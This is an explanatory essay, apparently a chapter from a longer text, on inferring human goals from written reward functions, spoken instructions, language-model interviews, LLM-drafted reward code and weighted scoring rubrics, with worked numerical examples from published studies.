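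The software then has to act in a grid where the food and water are only 3 steps apart. If it follows the designer's numbers literally, going back and forth earns 10 − 3 + 0.9 = 7.9 points over 16 steps, or 0.49 per step, which is better than the 0.3 per step from staying at the water, so the animal eats. If the software is 95% sure about thirst, the expected score is 0.95 × 16 = 15.2 for staying at the water and 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 13 = 12.85 for going back and forth, so the animal goes hungry. With the third model, the expected score is 10.3 for staying and 11.9 for going back and forth, so the animal eats.

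In this case, using the wrong model of the designer to infer what she wants is worse than following her reward function literally. IRD also makes no use of the fact that she gave her highest reward to being fed and not thirsty. A designer who cared only about thirst would have had no reason to rank that state above being hungry and not thirsty.

### Options the designer never had

The formula can also go wrong if the software is mistaken about what the designer could have written. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied robots that are wrong about the options a person chose from. They found that some of these errors make no difference on average, while others lead the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

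Suppose Alice dislikes grass, but her settings page has no control for the grass weight. In the training environment from the earlier example, nothing she can write makes the robot go round the grass, so her proxy gives no evidence about whether she minds it. If the software assumes she could have set a grass weight of −2, it calculates an 88% probability that she doesn't mind grass. Being wrong about whether an option was available is usually harmless if nobody would want that option, because such an option adds almost nothing to the constant Z(w).

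Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues could have typed any four numbers, but each tried only about four reward functions. IRD assumes that a designer has in effect compared all the possibilities. Suppose four out of five proxies keep the animal at the water, and a designer tries four at random and keeps the best. Even if she judges perfectly, there is a 0.8⁴ = 41% chance that none of her four gets the animal to the food. For a designer with a high β, the formula would give this outcome a probability near zero.

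The short lists in *Active Inverse Reward Design* avoid much of this problem. The software selects the five reward functions the designer sees, so it doesn't have to infer them.

### Estimating β for each kind of answer

Software can estimate β by giving people a task with a known goal and finding the value that best fits their answers. Suppose two routes differ by 2 units of reward, and a person picks the better one in 95% of comparisons. Her β for comparisons is ln(0.95 / 0.05) / 2 = 1.47. If 75% of the proxies she writes lead to the better route, her β for proxies is ln(0.75 / 0.25) / 2 = 0.55. Using 1.47 for both would overstate how reliable her proxies are.

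Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested this idea in simulations and with real people. Assuming that people are more reliable than they are made the learned reward much worse. Fitting β to data for each type of feedback improved the results, even when people had systematic biases that the formula doesn't describe. The value of β also affected which feedback was worth asking for, since demonstrations are usually more informative than comparisons but less informative when people are very unreliable.

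The hungry-thirsty example suggests why a fitted β helps with biases. If half of the designers who want the animal fed write proxies that keep it at the water, the best-fitting β for them is about 0. The software then learns nothing from the proxy, and with both true rewards still 50% likely, it would feed the animal in the new grid. But it also learns nothing from the designers who got it right. A single β for written rewards is also a compromise, because the experts succeeded much more often with adjacent corners than with opposite ones.

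### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that software can't learn both what people want and how they err just by observing them, however long it observes, without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, meaning whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

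Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite.
- She wants nothing and just behaves that way.

The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to separate her biases from her wishes.

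Formally, this also applies to written rewards, since writing is a kind of behaviour. Alice's grass weight of −2 fits a designer who dislikes grass just as well as one who loves grass and always gets the sign wrong. The IRD formula has the same ambiguity, because exp(β × w·φ̃) doesn't change if both β and w switch signs. Software rules out the second designer by assuming that β is positive, and no number of proxies could test that assumption.

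In practice, the theorem matters less for statements than for behaviour in general. A minus sign has an agreed meaning, and it's safe to assume that few designers reverse every sign. Researchers can also study designers whose goals they know, as Booth and colleagues did. Such studies still assume that participants wanted what the researchers asked them to want, which the $10 bonus makes plausible, and that people make similar mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

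Cases where both explanations are believable are harder. A designer who wants the animal fed but scores states one at a time could write the same four numbers as one who cares more about thirst. If they would also write the same numbers everywhere else, we can't tell them apart by collecting more proxies. We probably could by asking them to compare a fed animal with one that only drinks, provided that people compare trajectories more reliably than they write numbers.

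### Does a rough model beat literal obedience?

Defenders of IRD can reply that literal obedience also relies on a model of the designer, and a worse one, because it assumes that she never makes mistakes and foresaw every environment. The driving rewards and the hungry-thirsty study make that assumption hard to believe.

The best support from real people comes from Ratner and colleagues' studies, in which participants wrote a single reward function for several environments. Applying IRD to that function gave lower regret than following it as written, even though the participants' mistakes were real rather than simulated and the software used a crude model of them. He and Dragan's driving simulations also support this approach, even with a badly wrong β, but their simulated designer made only random mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that a model with a fitted β can be useful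 despite systematic biases, but they concern feedback such as demonstrations and comparisons, not written reward functions.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, software that wrongly treated the true reward as linear became confident and had high regret. Jeon and colleagues found that learning from people's choice of feedback type gave worse results if that choice was random. None of the supporting results come from designers who were pursuing their own goals and whose systematic mistakes the researchers had measured.

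A rough model seems most likely to help when the designer's mistakes lie outside the training environment, as with a forgotten vase or lava. The software then only has to stay uncertain about what she never tested, without modelling why she left it out. A rough model is riskier when she accepts bad behaviour in training, because IRD treats that behaviour as what she wanted. An engineer could reduce this risk by including habitual mistakes such as P25's among the possible explanations, or by asking the designer to compare a few trajectories before the software acts on its conclusion.

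## Rewards stated in words or drafted by language models

Most people will never write a reward function, but they often say what they want. If Alice says "keep off the lava", her robot can follow the words literally or treat them as evidence of what she wants, just as it can with a written reward function. Language models make both options practical and can also write the reward function for her.

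### A sentence as a proxy reward

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) treats speaking as a kind of reward design. A speaker picks the sentence that will make a listener do well, just as a designer picks the reward function that will make a robot do well. In the paper's example, the listener takes one of three different mushrooms from each patch. A mushroom's colour is worth +2 (green), 0 (red) or −2 (blue), and its texture is worth +1 (spotted), 0 (solid) or −1 (striped).

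The speaker can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one". A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. The speaker can also give a *description*, which states the weight of one feature, such as "green is +2". A literal listener believes it and expects every other feature to be worth 0.

The best thing to say depends on the speaker's *horizon* H, which is the number of patches she wants the sentence to help with. She can see only the first patch. Averaged over the patches, a sentence is worth

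(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches

Suppose this patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). With the β of 3 that Sumers and colleagues give the listener, four possible sentences compare as follows:

| Sentence | This patch | Future patches | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
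| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Spotted is +2" | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is best if only this patch matters. With four patches, the speaker does best by talking about green, even though nothing in front of her is green. The third sentence is false, but it works better than the true version because the listener follows a strong statement more reliably. In the simulations, speakers who could use either kind of sentence gave only descriptions when the horizon was longer than two.

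### Statements about places nobody has seen yet

Inverse reward design corresponds to a horizon of one, so Alice's robot learned nothing from a lava weight of −10 when training included no lava.

With a longer horizon, the robot can learn from the statement. Suppose Alice can say that lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, and that a literal robot would believe her. Every future place she considers offers the 3-step route over one cell of lava and the 6-step detour. If she says "−10" and β is 1, the probability that she dislikes lava is 0.33 for H = 1, 0.90 for H = 2 and 0.95 for H = 4. If she didn't dislike it, saying "−10" would send the robot on pointless detours, so she would be unlikely to say it. The robot can therefore avoid lava the first time it sees any.

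However, the robot has to know how far ahead Alice was thinking (her horizon). If she cares only about the patch in front of her and says "take the spotted red one", she may just mean that the others there are worse. A listener who assumes she is teaching a general lesson will overrate spotted and red mushrooms everywhere. In the simulations, a listener who assumed too long a horizon did worse than one who took the words literally.

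Sumers and colleagues therefore have the listener infer the horizon and the reward together. The listener starts by treating several horizons as equally likely, calculates how probable the sentence is under each combination of horizon and reward, and sums the results over the horizons. It then takes an instruction as evidence of a short horizon and a description as evidence of a longer one.

### How people used instructions and descriptions

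Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested the model with 99 people who played mushroom guides. Each person advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches. The guides chose from menus with 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four, as the model predicts.

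The researchers gave the resulting 2,772 sentences to simulated listeners. They measured the average reward in future patches, then let each listener also learn by trial and error and measured its total regret over 25 choices:

| Listener | Average future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sentence literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
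| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A listener who always chose the best mushroom would average 1.75, and one with no advice had a regret of 12.14. Assuming a horizon of 4 did little harm here, unlike in the simulations, probably because two thirds of the tourists were visiting more than one patch.

The two kinds of sentence differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Inferring the reward behind an instruction raised the future reward by 0.42 compared with following it literally. Most instructions (57%) named a mushroom that was not the best kind, often because the best kind wasn't in the patch. A literal listener keeps taking the named kind wherever it appears, even after learning that another is better.

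For descriptions, the inference *lowered* the reward by 0.07. The model assumes that speakers exaggerate when that helps, as with "spotted is +2" in the first table, so the inference treats the stated number as unreliable. But the guides almost always told the truth. This result favours taking Alice's "lava is −10" more or less literally, and Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for true statements to the model. The guides had an easier job than Alice, though, because the researchers told them the exact weights and let them check them at any time.

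### What the wording adds to the choice

People who speak freely often mix instructions and descriptions in one sentence. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, using a flight-booking game played by pairs of online workers. One player received a reward function with eight weights and described the flight she wanted from a set of three. The other player tried to book it and earned more points for choosing correctly in later rounds without asking for help.

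Their observation model mixes two reasons for saying something:

P(sentence) = α × P(sentence, if she is pointing out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(sentence, if she is describing her reward)

The number α is the speaker's "nearsightedness". Suppose Alice asks for "the nonstop one" when the only nonstop flight is also the cheapest. She may care about stops, or she may care about price and be using "nonstop" only to identify the flight. Suppose also that she is equally likely to say "nonstop" or "cheapest" when pointing out the flight, but always names what she cares about when describing her reward. With α = 0.5, she does each half the time, so she says "nonstop" with probability 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 if she cares about stops, and 0.25 if she cares about price. If the two were equally likely at first, the probability that she cares about stops rises from 50% to 75%. It would stay at 50% in a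 system that used only her choice of flight, and rise to 100% in one that treated every sentence as a description of her reward.

Lin and colleagues tested how often the inferred weights picked the best of three flights in new sets:

| Evidence used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The flight the sentence refers to | 52.8% |
| The sentence as a description | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Exact values of three of the eight weights | 60.2% |

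Most of the useful information came from the words. The flights helped more as the rounds went on, because people kept mentioning the same few features while each new choice also gave information about other features. Always using the better of the two single-source models would have reached 62.9%, so it would help to recognise when a word is only a label. The test used the 91 games in which the pairs had scored highest, so ordinary conversations are probably harder.

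These players, like the mushroom guides, were describing weights that the researchers had given them. The same is true of most studies of written reward functions, so it is still unclear how well people describe their own preferences.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, studied people's own preferences. They had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and asked it for the most informative next question. Depending on the group, it asked one of the following:

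- an invented case to judge, such as whether the person would read a particular article about yoga and mental health
- a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- an open question about the person's hobbies and why she enjoys them

GPT-4 judged which questions would be informative instead of calculating expected information gain from a list of possible rewards, so it could ask about features that nobody had put into the system.

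The researchers gave GPT-4 the interview transcript and a new case, and asked it for the probability that the person interviewed would say yes. If GPT-4 answers 0.8, it scores 0.8 if she says yes and 0.2 if she says no. The researchers measured how quickly this score improved over GPT-4's score without any interview.

The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of method and subject. In all three subjects, yes-or-no questions gave better results than a paragraph written by the person, although the study was too small to confirm this for the bread question. For articles, open questions also did significantly better than having people label existing articles. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and found judging cases and answering yes-or-no questions less demanding.

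For email addresses, the written paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. This may be noise, but some people had written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A system that treated her sentence as the definition of what she wanted would have rejected that address.

People also overestimated how much they had covered. Those who had written about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Omissions are hard to notice until a case exposes them, as with the vase and the lava. An interviewer can produce such cases before the system has to act.

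GPT-4 used the transcript as evidence in the sense that it could give a probability of 0.6 instead of applying a stated rule. But there was no observation model that an engineer could inspect or correct, so any allowance for forgetfulness or exaggeration was hidden inside GPT-4.

### A language model as the judge

A language model can also score an agent's behaviour during training. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, the user writes a description of what she wants or gives a few examples. After each episode, GPT-3 receives this text, an explanation of the task and a record of what the agent did. The agent gets a reward of 1 if GPT-3 classifies its behaviour as meeting the user's goal, and 0 otherwise.

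The agent therefore optimises GPT-3's interpretation of the text. The method does not allow for the possibility that the user described her goal badly, so it treats the text as the definition of that goal.

In one test, the agent had to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a particular style, such as "stubborn". The user's text contained three example negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation. GPT-3 judged 90% of episodes correctly, compared with 50% for a conventional model trained on the same three examples without the explanations. Agents trained on GPT-3's judgments negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained on the true reward. In a simpler bargaining game, where the user gave a single example, leaving out the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by about 32% on average.

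Ten people also chose their own styles, such as "polite" or "ambitious". They rated the agents trained on their examples 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style. Agents trained on the same examples with every yes and no reversed got 1.56. This shows that the text steers the agent, but an agent trained for the opposite style is a weak baseline.

### Reward functions drafted by language models

Asking a language model about every episode is slow, so many researchers have it write the reward function as code instead. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, split the job in two. A language model decides which terms the reward function should contain, and a numerical search sets their weights. The human supplies a description of the task and the code of the simulator. The process then repeats these steps:

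1. The language model drafts several reward functions.
2. The software checks how many drafts contain each term. A term that appears in nine of ten drafts has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one that appears in two has an uncertainty of 0.8.
3. It discards drafts that duplicate others, which saves training an agent on each of them.
4. For each remaining draft, *Bayesian optimisation* searches for good weights. It trains an agent with one set of weights, scores the agent, and uses the scores so far to predict which weights to try next.
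5. The language model sees the results and revises the terms.

Yang and colleagues want to give drafts with unusual terms more trials in the fourth step, because those terms may be valuable discoveries. But their printed algorithm divides the number of trials by the uncertainty, which would give those drafts fewer trials, so the division is probably a mistake. They report that, across 35 simulated robot tasks, their method produced better reward functions than earlier methods and used less computation.

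*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly combines uncertainty about the drafted reward code with Bayesian optimisation of the reward's separate terms.

Here "uncertainty" means disagreement among the drafts, not uncertainty about what the person wants. If all ten drafts omit the vase, the omission adds nothing to this uncertainty. The person's description guides the drafting, but the score in the fourth step determines which reward function is chosen, so in practice that score defines the goal. Someone still has to design the score, and it can miss something important, as with the itch-scratching robot that scored well while hurting its patient.

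*RHyVE* (2026) calls drafted reward functions "hypotheses", meaning that each one might help an agent learn at its present level of skill. The term makes the method sound closer to inverse reward design than it is. For example, when a robot arm is learning to open a cabinet, a reward for moving its hand towards the handle is useful at first. Once the hand is there, the same reward may encourage the arm to stay put instead of pulling. A reward for opening the door looks useless until the arm can get near the handle. *RHyVE* tests a small set of candidates at different levels of skill and switches between them during training.

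In the main cabinet task, this improved both the agent's best performance and the performance it retained. The best rule for switching depended on the set of candidates, and *RHyVE* does not guarantee that switching is safe. Its results still matter for inferring what people want, because software will be misled if it treats a reward function meant only for early training as evidence about the final goal, much as it would be by a lane-change penalty added to help a car learn.

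### Scoring rubrics as reward functions

Developers of language models often train them with rewards that software can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Most requests have no answer that can be checked this way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead uses a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. For a question about a fever, the criteria might be "says when to see a doctor" (weight 5), "names likely causes" (3) and "avoids jargon" (1). An answer that meets only the first and third gets 5 + 1 = 6 points. A reward for a correct maths answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, correctness, and a weight of 1.

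A rubric is a linear reward function whose features are written in words. It lists criteria, a judge decides which of them each answer meets, and training pushes the model towards answers with more points. The rubric defines the goal of training, so if nobody included "does not invent a dosage", an answer with an invented dosage loses no points.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that rubrics also help where answers can be checked. A correct answer to a maths problem may rest on faulty reasoning, which a rubric can penalise. One surveyed study got better results by combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions than by using either alone.

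Written criteria don't always capture how the people using them judge. *Autorubric* (2026) includes a test on marked exam answers. The data showed each answer's total mark and which criteria it met, but not how many points each criterion was worth. The paper estimated these weights by *least squares*, which finds the weights that best reproduce the marks. For three of the four questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks and were close to 1 or 2 points each, as intended in the rubric.

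For the remaining question, they explained only 54%. The graders had flagged 15 answers as correct overall, and 13 of these had full marks with no criteria ticked, evidently because the graders recognised a good answer and skipped the list. *Autorubric* also mentions manual adjustments to 17% of the answers, but the calculation subtracts these first, so the 13 answers are probably the main cause of the low figure. A model trained on that rubric would get no points for an answer the graders considered perfect.

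### Inferring and correcting the weights

Many systems give every criterion the same weight, so whoever divides up the rubric also determines how much each feature counts. If three criteria concern accuracy and one concerns clarity, accuracy gets 75% of the points, and splitting clarity into three criteria would reduce that to 50%. Decision analysts found that people's stated weights also shift when a feature is split, but with equal weights the shift is automatic.

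*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model compare the importance of the criteria in pairs, then revise comparisons that contradict each other. The resulting rubrics were up to 5.79% more accurate than equally weighted ones at predicting which of two answers people preferred. Training a small model with them as rewards improved its win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 40.87% over the untrained version, compared with 14.12% for equal weights.

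Asking people about the "importance" of features was unreliable for apartments and cars because they ignored each feature's range. This should be less of a problem for rubrics, since a criterion that an answer either meets or doesn't has only one possible range. But comparing every pair of criteria takes 45 comparisons for ten criteria and 190 for twenty, and the language model may lack the knowledge to judge what matters in fields such as healthcare. The weights also come from the language model's judgments of importance, which may differ from the user's.

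*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's preferences between reports to train a model that writes a new rubric for each research question. The rubrics contained 75,251 items, of which 78% rewarded something and 22% penalised an error or omission. Rewards went up to 5 points, while penalties were 1 or 2, so a report could make up for a serious error by meeting one critical criterion.

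Preferences between whole answers may not determine the weights, however. Suppose someone has lost her job, and she prefers a reply with three comforting remarks and two pieces of advice to a reply with one of each:

| Weights (comfort, advice) | Preferred reply | Other reply | New reply: 3 comforting remarks | New reply: 2 pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

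Both sets of weights explain her choice, but they give different results for the new replies. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that writes rubrics for emotional support. It rewards rubrics that score the preferred reply higher, and adds a second reward for those that give the most weight to the kind of support that reply uses most often. In the example, the second reward would favor the first row, because the preferred reply has more comfort than advice. This reward corrects the order of the weights but not their sizes.

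This is a kind of observation model, but a questionable one, because a good reply might contain five comforting sentences and a single mention of a crisis line, and the crisis line could matter most. A simpler solution in this example would be for the system to keep both sets of weights, show the person the two new replies, and ask which she prefers before training a model on either.
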